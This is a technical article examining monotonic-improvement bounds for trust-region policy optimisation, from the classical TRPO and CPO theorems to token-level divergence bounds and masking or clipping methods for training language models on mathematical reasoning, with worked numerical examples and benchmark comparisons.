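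The two-hour thermostat, which has no discounting, provides a check. Under the old policy, V is 1.71 at the start, 0.9 at 68° with an hour left, and 0 at 64°. At the start, turning the heater on has an advantage of 0.19 and leaving it off has an advantage of −1.71. At 68°, these advantages are 0.1 and −0.9. The learned policy heats with probability 0.7, so its expected advantage is −0.38 at the start and −0.2 at 68°. It reaches 68° with probability 0.7, so its expected total advantage is −0.38 − 0.7 × 0.2 = −0.52, which matches the outcome loss of 0.52 calculated from the table of episodes.

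### The surrogate and its error

The identity weights states by the new policy's visits, which nobody knows before running that policy. Replacing them with the old policy's visits gives the surrogate:

$$\text{surrogate gain}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{old}},\,a\sim \text{new}}\big[A(s,a)\big].$$

The old policy's episodes are enough to estimate it, because one can reweight each recorded action by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities.

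The old thermostat reaches 68° with probability 0.9, so the surrogate gain is −0.38 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.56. The error of 0.04 is the product of two changes of 0.2, one in the probability of heating at 68° and the other in the probability of reaching 68°. If the new policy heats with probability 0.9 + x in every state, the surrogate gain is 2.8x and the true gain is 2.8x + x². The error is then x², so halving the change in policy halves the surrogate gain but quarters the error.

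The same happens in general. Write Ā(s) for the new policy's expected advantage in state s. Subtracting the surrogate from the identity gives

$$\text{true gain}-\text{surrogate gain}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\big[d_{\text{new}}(s)-d_{\text{old}}(s)\big]\,\bar A(s).$$

The term in brackets is the change in state visits. Ā(s) is zero when the policies agree in state s, so it measures the change in actions. Both changes are at most proportional to the size of the update, so their product is second order.

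In the thermostat example, the error happened to favour the new policy. Suppose instead that an inspection robot's old policy always carries out two checks on each part. Skipping a check saves 1 unit, but skipping both lets through a defect that loses 11. If the new policy skips each check independently with probability x, the surrogate gain is 2x, because the old policy never reaches the second check after skipping the first. The true gain is 2x − 11x². At x = 0.05, the surrogate gain is 0.1 and the true gain is about 0.07. At x = 0.5, the surrogate gain is 1, but the robot loses 1.75. Maximising the surrogate with no limit on the update would make the robot skip every check and lose 9 units per part. As Schulman and colleagues explain, the surrogate accounts for the first disagreement between the policies, so its error comes from episodes with two or more.

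### Three theorems and one argument

The most recent of the three standard theorems, by Achiam and colleagues, follows quickly from the formula for the error. Let ε be the largest absolute value of Ā(s) in any state. The sum is then at most 2ε times the TV between the two visitation distributions, which is at most γ/(1−γ) times the average TV over the old policy's visits. So

$$J(\text{new})-J(\text{old})\ \ge\ \text{surrogate gain}-\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\times(\text{average TV}).$$

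The penalty looks first order because it contains TV only once, but ε also shrinks as the policies get closer.

Kakade and Langford's earlier theorem covers only mixtures, in which the new policy follows a target policy with probability α at each step and the old policy otherwise. The mixture's expected advantage in each state is α times the target's, and its TV from the old policy is at most α. Substituting both into the bound above gives a penalty of 2εγα²/(1−γ)², where ε is now the target policy's largest expected advantage. Their own penalty is slightly smaller, with 1−γ(1−α) in place of one factor of 1−γ. They report a two-state example in which their bound is exact for every α, so the penalty does not come only from loose steps in the proof.

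Updating a neural network rarely produces such a mixture, so Schulman and colleagues extended the result to arbitrary policies. Here α is the largest TV between the two policies in any state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any single action. Moving a probability of α between actions changes the expected advantage by at most 2αε, which doubles the constant in the penalty. Their proof runs the two policies side by side with the same random numbers, as in the coupling argument for whole episodes.

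| Theorem | New policy | ε (an absolute value) | Divergence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Mixture of the old policy and a target | Largest expected advantage of the target policy in any state | Weight α on the target | 2εγα²/(1−γ)² |
| 2015 | Any | Largest advantage of any action in any state | Largest TV in any state, α | 4εγα²/(1−γ)² |
| 2017 | Any | Largest expected advantage of the new policy in any state | Average TV over the old policy's visits, ᾱ | 2εγᾱ/(1−γ)² |

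Later papers quote these penalties with different constants, mostly because they define the symbols differently. *Align and Filter* (2026) gives the 2015 penalty as 4γε/(1−γ)² times the largest KL. Schulman and colleagues derived that form from TV² ≤ KL, but Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter bound TV² ≤ KL/2, so the 4 could be a 2. Qi and colleagues write 2ξγ/(1−γ)² times the largest squared TV. The 2 is correct if ξ is the largest difference between two actions' advantages in the same state, but if ξ is the largest single advantage, the proofs above give 4. Kakade and Langford multiply all returns by 1−γ, which shrinks the advantages by the same factor and so leaves the form of their theorem unchanged.

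*Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) improves on the 2017 theorem by replacing its ε with half the difference between the new policy's highest and lowest expected advantages across states. This is never larger than ε, and it halves the penalty if the expected advantages run from 0 to ε. In an aside, the paper also applies Pinsker's limit on the TV, √(KL/2), to the sum of absolute differences in probability. That sum is twice the TV, so the limit stated there is too small by a factor of 2.

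The 2015 bound becomes an algorithm when each update chooses the policy with the highest score, defined as surrogate gain minus penalty. The old policy scores zero, so the chosen policy scores at least zero. The bound guarantees that a policy's true gain is at least its score, so expected return never falls from one update to the next.

### The numbers at γ = 0.99

With γ = 0.99, the 2015 penalty is 39,600ε times the largest squared TV or, in the KL form, times the largest KL. The surrogate gain from an update with largest TV α is at most 2αε/(1−γ), or 200αε. The bound can certify an improvement only if 200α is greater than 39,600α², which requires α to be below about 0.005. The new policy can therefore shift at most about half a percentage point of probability in any state if the bound is to certify an improvement.

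The threshold is (1−γ)/(2γ), both for the average TV in the 2017 theorem and for the mixture weight in the 2002 penalty as the table gives it. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL of 0.00005 keeps TV below this threshold. Schulman and colleagues used this discount factor in their experiments, but with an average KL limit of 0.01, about 200 times as large.

Kakade and Langford also derive the best mixture weight when only the limit on rewards constrains ε. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 100, and the target policy's advantage is 10 when averaged over the states the old policy visits. The recommended weight is then 0.00025, so the new policy follows the target in one decision out of 4,000. The guaranteed gain in return is 0.125.

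For larger steps, Achiam and colleagues bound the loss instead. Their update maximises the surrogate among policies whose average KL from the old one is at most δ. The old policy is among the candidates, so the surrogate gain can't be negative. The most the update can lose is then the penalty, which Pinsker's inequality limits to

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For δ = 0.01, the bound is about 1,400ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.07.

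Whether ε is that small depends on how much single actions matter. If the KL is at most 0.01 in every state, the TV in every state is at most 0.071, and ε is at most 0.071 times the largest difference between two actions' advantages in the same state. The loss bound is then 99 times that difference. If choosing the worst action instead of the best reduces the return by as much as one step's reward, the theorem does not rule out a loss of 99 out of a possible 100. The simpler bound α/(1−γ)² from the previous section gives 707 for the same TV, so the surrogate improves the bound, but not enough to give a useful guarantee at this step size.

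### Where bounded rewards enter

Rewards affect the penalty only through ε. If each reward is between 0 and 1, V is between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so no advantage can exceed 1/(1−γ) in absolute value. Substituting this limit for ε in the 2015 penalty gives 4γα²/(1−γ)³, or 3.96 million times α² at γ = 0.99. A TV of 0.005 then gives a penalty of 99. Metelli and colleagues' version for non-negative rewards has half this coefficient.

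Advantages can be limited even when rewards have no useful limit. An action's advantage is an average over the environment's randomness, so individual rewards may have no maximum, as long as no action in any state has an extreme average effect. The advantages may also be far smaller than 1/(1−γ). In a system that recovers quickly from any mistake, one wrong action might reduce the expected return by at most 2 units, which lowers the coefficient from 3.96 million to 79,200. Ross and colleagues' bound for imitation learning used the same property.

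The guarantee holds only if advantages are bounded. The surrogate weights expected harm in each state by how often the old policy visits it. But the new policy may reach states that the old one almost never visits, and a single action there could do any amount of harm. Recent theoretical papers therefore assume bounded advantages, including *GIPO* (2026), which adapts the argument to data from older policies. The results for costs below likewise require costs that are bounded with probability 1.

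### Costs and constraints

A developer may want to limit some cost, such as collisions, as well as maximise reward. In a constrained problem, each step has a reward and a cost, and a policy is acceptable only if its expected total cost, J_C, is at most a limit d. The performance-difference identity holds for costs too, and the worst case is now an increase:

$$J_C(\text{new})\le J_C(\text{old})+\text{surrogate cost increase}+\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\times(\text{average TV}).$$

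Here ε_C is the new policy's largest expected advantage for the cost, again in absolute value.

If an update keeps the entire right-hand side at or below d, the new policy is certain to satisfy the constraint. Because such updates are very small when γ is close to 1, Achiam and colleagues' practical method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), drops the last term and limits the average KL to δ instead. The constraint can then fail, but an exact solution of the update problem has an expected cost of at most

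$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This overshoot is measured from d, not from the previous policy's cost, so it doesn't accumulate from update to update as long as each update can meet the surrogate constraint. The bound on lost return does allow losses to accumulate, because each loss is measured from the previous policy's return.

Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, for which the possible overshoot is about 5,630ε_C. Their cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. Guaranteeing an overshoot of less than 10 would require an ε_C below 0.0018.

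CPO did far better in experiments than the bound suggests. Simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle while having to stay inside a narrower safe zone, or for collecting apples while having to avoid bombs. CPO kept the constrained cost close to its limit in every environment, and almost exactly at the limit in the simpler ones. A standard alternative, which adjusts a penalty on cost during training, usually satisfied the constraint by the end but often violated it earlier. With a fixed penalty, the results depended heavily on the penalty's size. For a four-legged robot on the circle task, a coefficient of 1 led to huge costs, while with a coefficient of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

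Part of CPO's success came from a safety margin that the theorem doesn't cover. In most of the experiments, the algorithm constrained the cost plus a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. Without the margin, the robots came close to satisfying the constraint but were less reliable. When an update went wrong and no nearby policy met the constraint, the algorithm took a step to reduce cost, regardless of reward.

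*ProSh* (2025) argues that methods like CPO never formally guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training. This is true of CPO's practical algorithm, whose theorem allows an update to overshoot the cost limit. ProSh instead restricts the agent's actions and falls back on a learned backup policy, so its bounds depend on the accuracy of the backup's cost estimates. Another response is to change the shape of the trust region. C-TRPO, as described in *CSPO* (2026), uses a divergence that takes the cost constraint into account, which makes updates more conservative near the constraint's boundary. If the policy is already unsafe, C-TRPO minimises cost within an ordinary KL limit.

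*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the overshoot bound to a stricter constraint that accounts for both the mean and the variability of costs. Like CPO's bound, the new one grows with 1/(1−γ)² and leaves out errors in estimating advantages and expected costs from samples.

### From the proof to the algorithm

Schulman and colleagues describe three differences between their theorem and their practical algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). The theorem's penalty would make steps too small to be practical, so TRPO replaces it with a fixed limit on KL. This limit applies to the average KL, although the proof needs the maximum. The theorem also assumes exact advantages, whereas TRPO estimates them from samples. *Align and Filter* adds that ε is hard to evaluate because it is a maximum over all states.

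The 2017 theorem addresses the use of averages by putting the average TV in its penalty, but ε is still a maximum over all states. At TRPO's usual step size, the theorem also only bounds the loss. The theorems therefore do not explain TRPO's tendency to improve steadily, which was established by experiments.

In those experiments, TRPO learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, with learning curves averaged over five runs. An older method with a fixed penalty coefficient instead of a fixed KL limit did well on the easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forward. The evidence that average KL can replace maximum KL is more limited, because Schulman and colleagues could compare them only on balancing a pole on a cart, where the version using maximum KL learned somewhat more slowly. TRPO beat earlier methods on some of seven Atari games and lost on others, with one run per game.

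TRPO also relies on a line search, which shrinks a proposed step until the surrogate improves and the KL limit holds. Without it, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined performance. The line search evaluates the surrogate on old data, so it catches errors in solving the update problem but can't detect how far the surrogate differs from the true gain because the new policy visits states at different rates.

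Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is further from the theorem. It checks only the probability ratios of sampled actions and enforces no divergence limit. In *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) call its connection to TRPO "rather heuristic" and instead analyse it as gradient ascent with reused data. PPO collects episodes, then takes several steps on them before collecting more. The later steps follow a surrogate gradient, which differs from the true gradient by at most a constant R times the distance the network's parameters have moved since the data were collected.

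With exact gradients and a small enough step size, they show that the smallest squared gradient reached during training is at most the sum of two terms. The first is twice the gap between the initial return and the best achievable return, divided by the step size and by the total number of steps, so it shrinks as training continues. The second comes from reusing data. It grows roughly with the square of the step size and the square of the number of steps per round, and it is zero when each round has only one step. They also prove a version for sampled data. Both results assume bounded rewards, smooth policies and bounded advantage estimates. Unlike the trust-region theorems, they guarantee that training gets close to a point where small changes no longer help much, but individual updates may still make the policy worse.

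A guarantee against getting worse doesn't ensure progress. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. With 50 states, a policy that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. Until it does, every estimated advantage is zero, and leaving the policy unchanged satisfies all the theorems above.

Their remedy is to start episodes from a wide range of states. The guaranteed improvement then applies to the average return from those starting states. They note that one can't always improve the return from the real starting states at the same time.

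### Guarantees with estimated advantages

If the advantages are estimated, the surrogate has an error that does not shrink as the update gets smaller. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states a bound that subtracts twice the largest error, divided by 1−γ. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 in a single state therefore lowers the guaranteed return by 20 units. The paper's method learns from imagined episodes in a model of the environment and cuts an episode short where the model seems unreliable. At that point it relies on a learned estimate of V, whose error has no proven limit, so the paper concludes that the method cannot guarantee steady improvement.

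Kakade and Langford had dealt with sampling error in 2002. Their algorithm first finds a promising target policy by any method, then runs fresh episodes to estimate the target's average advantage to within ε/3, where ε is now a chosen tolerance. It stops if the estimate is below 2ε/3, and otherwise moves towards the target with a weight that allows for the error. With high probability, every update improves the return. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.1, each update gains at least 0.00014, so the algorithm must stop within 7,200 updates. Poor value estimates can make it stop too early, but only sampling error can make it accept a harmful update, and the probability of that is small. The algorithm needs a large number of fresh episodes for each tiny step, and a system that can be restarted in chosen states.

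TRPO and PPO usually take their advantages from a neural network that estimates V, and they have no such test. Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* that the improvement guarantees often fail in this setting, because the theory needs accurate values for essentially every state and action. They restore a guarantee by deliberately underestimating the values.

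The method gives each pair of state and action an estimated value f(s, a), which must be no higher than the expected reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step under the current policy. Applying this condition repeatedly shows that f can't exceed the policy's true value. In each round, the method considers the functions that the approximator can represent and that satisfy the condition, and chooses the one farthest above the previous estimate. The new policy then favours the actions with the highest estimates. The estimates never fall, and each new policy's true value is at least as high as its estimate.

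The conservative variant, CRPI, mixes the new choices with the old policy, as Kakade and Langford did, and sets the weight by maximising a lower bound on the gain. That bound comes from a version of the performance-difference lemma that holds for any f satisfying the condition. It measures the gain from the estimate, not from the old policy's true return. If the old policy's true return is 70 and its estimate is 60, a guaranteed gain of 5 ensures a return of only 65. The true return can therefore fall towards the guaranteed minimum, even though that minimum never decreases.

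The condition must also hold for every state and action, which requires a model of the environment. In small simulations where a model was available, the version without mixing learned faster than earlier methods on an inventory problem and ended with better policies. On a task with sparse rewards, CRPI learned more slowly but often finished with a better policy. Eshwar and colleagues adapted the approach to simulated robots, where it matched or beat standard algorithms. The estimates in the robot simulations were often, but not always, below the measured returns, as the theory requires.

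## Improvement bounds for long generated sequences

The trust-region theorems in the previous section assume discounted rewards, but a language model may write thousands of tokens before a checker scores the whole response. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives after 4,096 tokens would count for about 10⁻¹⁸ of its value, so developers set γ to 1. This makes the factor 1/(1−γ)² in the theorems' penalties infinite. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fibration Policy Optimization* that the trust region in which the classical theorem guarantees improvement then contains only the current policy. They note that some positive limit on TV may still keep training stable, but developers have to find it by tuning.

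Responses have a maximum length, T, which can replace the effective horizon. Li and colleagues, in their work on trust-region masking, and Qi and colleagues both derive improvement bounds for T-token responses with a single reward at the end.

### Differences between sampling and training

In the classical theorems, the old and new policies are identical until an update, but in language-model training they usually differ from the start because developers generate responses with software built for speed and calculate gradients with different software. Computers round when they add numbers, so the order of addition affects the result. The two programs add in different orders and often at different precision, so the same weights produce slightly different token probabilities.

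Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, can magnify these differences. If two experts have nearly equal scores, rounding can determine which one the model uses. Li and colleagues give an example in which a token has probability 0.9 in the sampling software and about 0.001 in the training software.

When sampling and training run at the same time, the responses come from older weights, which adds to the mismatch. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and sent new weights to the sampling software either after every step or after every eight steps. The model's benchmark score stayed near 0.30 with updates at every step, but with updates every eight steps it peaked near 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14.

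In this section, the reference policy is the one that generated the responses, including any effects of the sampling software. The theorems compare it with the updated weights as the training software runs them. Users normally get responses from those weights through sampling software, so the guarantees leave out one more small mismatch, between how the training software and the sampling software run the updated weights.

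### From T² to T

Let ρ_t be the probability of token t under the new policy divided by its probability under the sampling policy, and let R be the reward, between 0 and 1. The true and surrogate gains are

$$\text{true gain}=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,(\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_T-1)\big],\qquad \text{surrogate gain}=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\Big],$$

with both averages taken over the sampling policy's responses. The surrogate counts each token's change separately and drops every term in which changes at two or more tokens multiply. Both formulas assume that the sampling policy can produce every token that the new policy can. Yang and colleagues therefore turn off a common sampling option that discards unlikely tokens.

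Let ε be the largest TV between the two next-token distributions after any text, and δ the largest KL, with the sampling policy first. By the performance-difference identity, the surrogate's error at position t is the new policy's expected advantage averaged over its own texts up to that point, minus the same quantity averaged over the sampling policy's texts. No token can change the expected reward by more than 1, so the expected advantage is at most 2ε in absolute value. By the coupling argument, the TV between the two sets of texts is at most (t−1)ε. The error at position t is therefore at most 2 × 2ε × (t−1)ε, and adding up the positions gives

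$$|\text{error}|\le 4\varepsilon^2\sum_{t=1}^{T}(t-1)=2T(T-1)\,\varepsilon^2\le T(T-1)\,\delta,$$

where the last step is Pinsker's inequality. Li and colleagues work this out for responses of 4,096 tokens and a per-token KL of at most 0.0001. The error bound is 1,677, although the reward never exceeds 1.

Better limits on how much the texts differ tighten the error bound. The KL between texts grows by at most δ per token, so by Pinsker's inequality the TV before position t is at most √((t−1)δ/2). Using this in place of (t−1)ε gives an error of at most (4/3)T^(3/2)δ, or 35. Alternatively, the KL between the beginnings of responses cannot exceed the KL between whole responses. If the measured KL between whole responses is 0.01, the TV between their beginnings is at most 0.071 at every position, and the error is at most 2T√(0.01δ), or 8.2.

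The last column below adds direct measurements of TV, which the example sets at 0.005 for the worst token and 0.05 for whole responses.

| Limit on how far the earlier text has shifted | Growth | Error bound from KL | Error bound with TV also measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling, token by token | T² | 1,677 | 839 |
| Pinsker, on the KL so far | T^(3/2) | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Divergence between whole responses | T | 8.2 | 4.1 |

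The bound in the last row grows in proportion to T only if the divergence between whole responses stays fixed as they get longer. In the example, the whole-response KL of 0.01 is about a fortieth of what the per-token limit allows. If the KL at every token reached the limit δ, the whole-response KL would be Tδ, and the bound would again grow as T^(3/2).

Li and colleagues also derive an adaptive bound, which replaces the largest TV at each position with the average. Their table lists only the worst case of this bound, which is 35 when calculated from KL alone, but a whole-response KL of 0.01 limits it to 5.8. All these figures are twice as large as necessary. Expected reward lies between 0 and 1, so the range-times-TV bound limits the expected advantage to ε rather than 2ε. Halving 4.1 still leaves an error bound of about 2, which is twice the range of the reward.

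### What an error bound of 4.1 can certify

An update is certain to help if its surrogate gain is larger than the error bound. The surrogate gain can fall outside the range of the reward, so an error bound above 1 can still be useful. For example, an update with a surrogate gain of 5 and an error of at most 4.1 would certainly be an improvement.

However, no update that fits the example can have such a surrogate gain. Under the sampling policy, the terms ρ_t − 1 have mean zero and are uncorrelated across positions, so the variance of their sum is the sum of the average per-token chi-square divergences. When all ratios are close to 1, chi-square is about twice KL, so a whole-response KL of 0.01 gives a variance of about 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. A reward between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most ½, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the surrogate gain is at most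 about 0.07. Allowing for occasional large ratios raises this limit only to about 0.09.

The bounds of 8.2 and 4.1 are therefore too large to establish any improvement in this example, although Li and colleagues describe their guarantees as the first non-vacuous ones for long responses. At this length, the T^(3/2) bound falls below the largest possible surrogate gain only when the per-token KL is below roughly 2 × 10⁻⁸.

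The same figures do give a useful loss bound. The per-token limit alone limits the KL between whole responses to 0.41, and by Pinsker's inequality the loss is then at most 0.45. With the measured whole-response KL of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.07, so if the sampling policy solves 60 per cent of problems, the new policy solves at least 53 per cent. The loss bound is much smaller than the improvement bound because it compares whole responses once, whereas the improvement bound assumes the worst advantage and the worst shift at each of 4,096 positions and adds the results.

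These losses can accumulate, however, and after 15 updates the permitted total is more than the whole range of the reward.

A limit on chi-square can certify improvement at this length. Let W_t be the product of the ratios for the tokens before position t. Subtracting the surrogate gain from the true gain leaves the average of R × Σ(W_t − 1)(ρ_t − 1), whose terms are again uncorrelated across positions. If chi-square is at most c after every text, adding up their variances gives

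$$|\text{error}|\le \tfrac12\sqrt{(1+c)^T-1-cT}.$$

For T = 4,096 and c = 0.0002, which matches a KL of 0.0001 when all ratios are near 1, the error is at most 0.34. For c = 0.00002, the error is at most 0.03. The surrogate gain can exceed 0.1, so some updates would pass the test. But the limit has to hold after every text the sampling policy could write, and a single change of expert that makes a rare token common would violate it.

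### Why ratio clipping is a poor proxy for TV

None of these bounds applies unless something limits the divergence at every token. PPO drops a sampled token from the gradient if its ratio is already outside a set range and the update would move it further out. Qi and colleagues compare this check with the formula for TV:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\rho_t-1|\,\big].$$

PPO in effect estimates this average from one sample. In the earlier example, where a dominant token falls from probability 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is within PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 in 99 samples out of 100. If the probabilities of all the other tokens grow by the same factor, the remaining sample has a ratio of 20. That sample contributes half of the average, but a one-sample estimate will usually leave it out.

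Yang and colleagues point out that if every token's ratio stayed within 0.2 of 1, TV would be at most 0.1. Checking one token's ratio doesn't show whether the rest of the vocabulary stays within that range.

Clipping also blocks small changes that matter for learning. Qi and colleagues examined a 4-billion-parameter model during training and found that the tokens PPO's rule clipped most often included digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since". In another experiment, most clipped tokens had probabilities below about 0.15, and removing the clipping range for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 substantially sped up learning.

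Their alternative, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), drops a token from the gradient if the update would move its ratio further from 1 and the estimated divergence is already above a threshold. Storing the full distribution at every position would take too much memory, so the simplest version uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, and another version tracks the 20 most likely tokens. Both estimates can be lower than the true TV but never higher, so they can miss a violation. In one training run the top 20 tokens held at least 99.4 per cent of the probability, so the second version could underestimate the TV only slightly.

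### The average-divergence bound

Qi and colleagues prove two lower bounds on the gain. Let ξ be the largest absolute reward, and let S be the sum of the per-token TVs over a response, averaged over the sampling policy's responses. Then

$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \text{surrogate gain}-2\xi\,T(T-1)\,\varepsilon^2,\qquad \text{true gain}\ \ge\ \text{surrogate gain}-4\xi S.$$

They recommend the bound with S for long responses because its penalty has no factor of T², but it can never guarantee an improvement. At each position, the surrogate gain is at most ξ times the average of |ρ_t − 1|, which equals 2ξ times the average TV. Summed over all positions, the gain is at most 2ξS, while the penalty is 4ξS. The right-hand side is therefore at most −2ξS, so an algorithm that maximised it would leave the model unchanged.

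The simple coupling argument already limits the loss to 2ξS, because the range of rewards is at most 2ξ and the TV between whole responses is at most S. The average-divergence bound is therefore never tighter than this one, which needs no surrogate. Yang and colleagues build their method on the same inequality and note that improvement depends on the surrogate gain exceeding the penalty, but here it cannot.

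The bound with T² can guarantee improvement only for tiny updates. The surrogate gain is at most 2ξTε, so it can exceed the penalty only if ε is below 1/(T−1). For the 16,384-token responses in three of Qi and colleagues' five large experiments, that limit is about 0.00006. Those experiments used a TV threshold of 0.2, more than 3,000 times as large. If the TV reached 0.2 after some text, the penalty would be about 21 million times the largest reward.

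*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from the 2015 theorem and presents controlling the largest TV as a formal guarantee of steady improvement. This guarantee also requires the surrogate gain to exceed the penalty.

### Masking whole responses

Li and colleagues argue that dropping individual tokens from the gradient cannot restore the guarantee, because the divergence between the two policies stays the same whichever tokens the gradient includes. Their method, trust region masking, compares the stored and current distributions at every position and discards the whole response if any token's KL is above a threshold. A variant uses the average KL per token instead.

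Discarding responses does not change the two policies either. The theorem requires the KL to be below the threshold after every text the model could write, so if the method discards even one response, the condition is false. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and use masking only to test the condition on the sampled responses and to remove those most likely to cause a destructive update. They recommend keeping at least 70 per cent of responses, but the theorem does not apply at a rate of 70 per cent.

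They also prove a version without that condition. This bound subtracts three terms: the fraction of discarded responses, the TV between whole responses, and a limit on the error among accepted responses. With rewards between 0 and 1, discarding 30 per cent of responses lowers the bound by 0.3 before the other two terms are subtracted. For a mask based on sampled ratios, the available limit on the third term grows exponentially with the threshold.

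Masking also discards long responses more often, because they have more tokens that could exceed the threshold. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, the method keeps 66 per cent of 4,096-token responses but only 19 per cent of 16,384-token ones. Li and colleagues propose versions that average the deviations over the response to reduce this bias.

### Position weights and prefix budgets

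Changing an early token affects more of the response than changing a late one, because the early token is part of the context for more tokens. The T² bound multiplies the divergence at position t by the number of tokens still to come, T − t. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* uses this weighting to replace DPPO's single threshold with cumulative prefix-divergence policy optimization (CPPO).

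CPPO multiplies the TV at each position by a weight that falls steadily from 1 at the first token to 0.8 at the last, then compares the result with the threshold. For a threshold of 0.15, the permitted TV rises from 0.15 to about 0.19 over the response. CPPO also has a prefix budget, which limits the average weighted TV from the start of the response to each later point. Suppose the budget is 0.015 per token and the first ten tokens, with weights close to 1, have a total TV of 0.25. The budget allows 0.15 for those ten tokens plus an initial 0.15, for a total of 0.30. That leaves 0.05 for the next token instead of the usual 0.15.

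With equal weights, the budget replaces one of the two factors of ε in the T² penalty. Early errors do the most damage, but the average divergence over any opening stretch of tokens cannot exceed the budget, so the worst case is a divergence equal to the budget at every token. If δ is now the per-token TV threshold and b is the budget, the penalty falls from 2ξT(T−1)δ² to 2ξT(T−1)δb. For δ = 0.15 and b = 0.015, it is ten times smaller.

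The smaller penalty does not make improvement easier to certify, because the budget also limits the surrogate gain to roughly 2ξTb. The gain and the penalty shrink together, and δ must still be below about 1/(T−1). The position weights make the proven bound worse, because they relax the threshold for late tokens without tightening it for early ones. With a minimum weight of 0.8, they increase the penalty by a quarter. For responses of 8,000 tokens, the final penalty is about 360,000 times the largest reward, compared with 2.9 million times for a uniform threshold.

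### Experiments on mathematical reasoning

Most of the experiments train Qwen3 models on all or part of DAPO-Math, a set of about 17,000 problems with checkable answers. They test the models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with 30 problems a year for strong school students.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base and tested it on AIME 2025, averaging over 32 answers per problem. PPO's clipping widened the gap between the two software systems' probabilities and lowered the score, compared with a method that corrected for the ratios without clipping. Masking responses with a maximum KL above 0.05, or an average above 0.001, kept the gap small and the score rising. Thresholds twice as loose failed when used separately but worked when combined.

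The maximum of 0.05 is 500 times the per-token KL in their numerical example. At a length of 4,096 tokens, it gives an error bound of about 2,600, even with every TV capped at 1. An average of 0.001 allows a KL of 4.1 over the same length, so Pinsker's inequality does not give a useful loss bound either.

Qi and colleagues first tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already sometimes solve, so a stable method should approach 100 per cent accuracy. DPPO came close, but training collapsed with CISPO, which keeps every token's gradient but caps the ratio that weights it. Training also collapsed with a method that measured ratios from the training software's recalculated probabilities instead of the sampling policy's. The second collapse fits the theory, because the bounds depend on divergence from the policy that generated the data.

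They then looked for the smallest intervention that would prevent collapse, and found it was enough to block updates on poorly rewarded responses that lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more. These were at most 0.5 per cent of all updates. A threshold of 0.8 did not prevent collapse. The successful rule still lets a token's probability fall by almost 0.5, so it can't keep TV near the level the theorem requires. Its success is therefore evidence about what destabilises training, not about the bound.

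In five larger experiments on 8- and 30-billion-parameter models, Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with CISPO and with GRPO using a raised upper clipping limit. They tracked scores on AIME 2024 and 2025, averaged over 32 answers per problem. DPPO learned faster and reached better final scores than the baselines, which were often unstable or collapsed. On the 30-billion-parameter base model, DPPO did better than baselines that had the extra help of reusing the sampling software's choice of experts during training.

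*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* compares most of these methods directly, along with MinPRO, which adjusts each token's update using ratios from earlier in the response. Each entry is a method's best score within the same number of training steps. Scores are percentages averaged over AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026, with 16 answers per problem.

| Method | 1.7B, already fine-tuned | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
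|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| Response masking, average KL | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| MinPRO | 27.7 | 11.0 | 29.7 | 48.1 |
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| Response masking, maximum KL | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| CISPO | 28.8 | 11.9 | 29.6 | collapsed |

CPPO has the best score in every column. It leads the next-best method by 0.9 to 5.6 points, or from less than one problem to five out of 90. Choosing each method's best checkpoint by its score on the test problems also favours methods whose scores fluctuate more. CPPO's advantage is more convincing on the largest model than on the 1.7-billion-parameter base model.

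Rules with stronger proven bounds did not consistently score higher. Masking by maximum KL is closest to Li and colleagues' theorem, but on the largest model it did far worse than masking by average KL. That model also wrote the longest responses, which a maximum rule discards most often. In a separate test on the fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model, position weights without the prefix budget did better than DPPO, even though they only loosen DPPO's thresholds, which weakens the bound.

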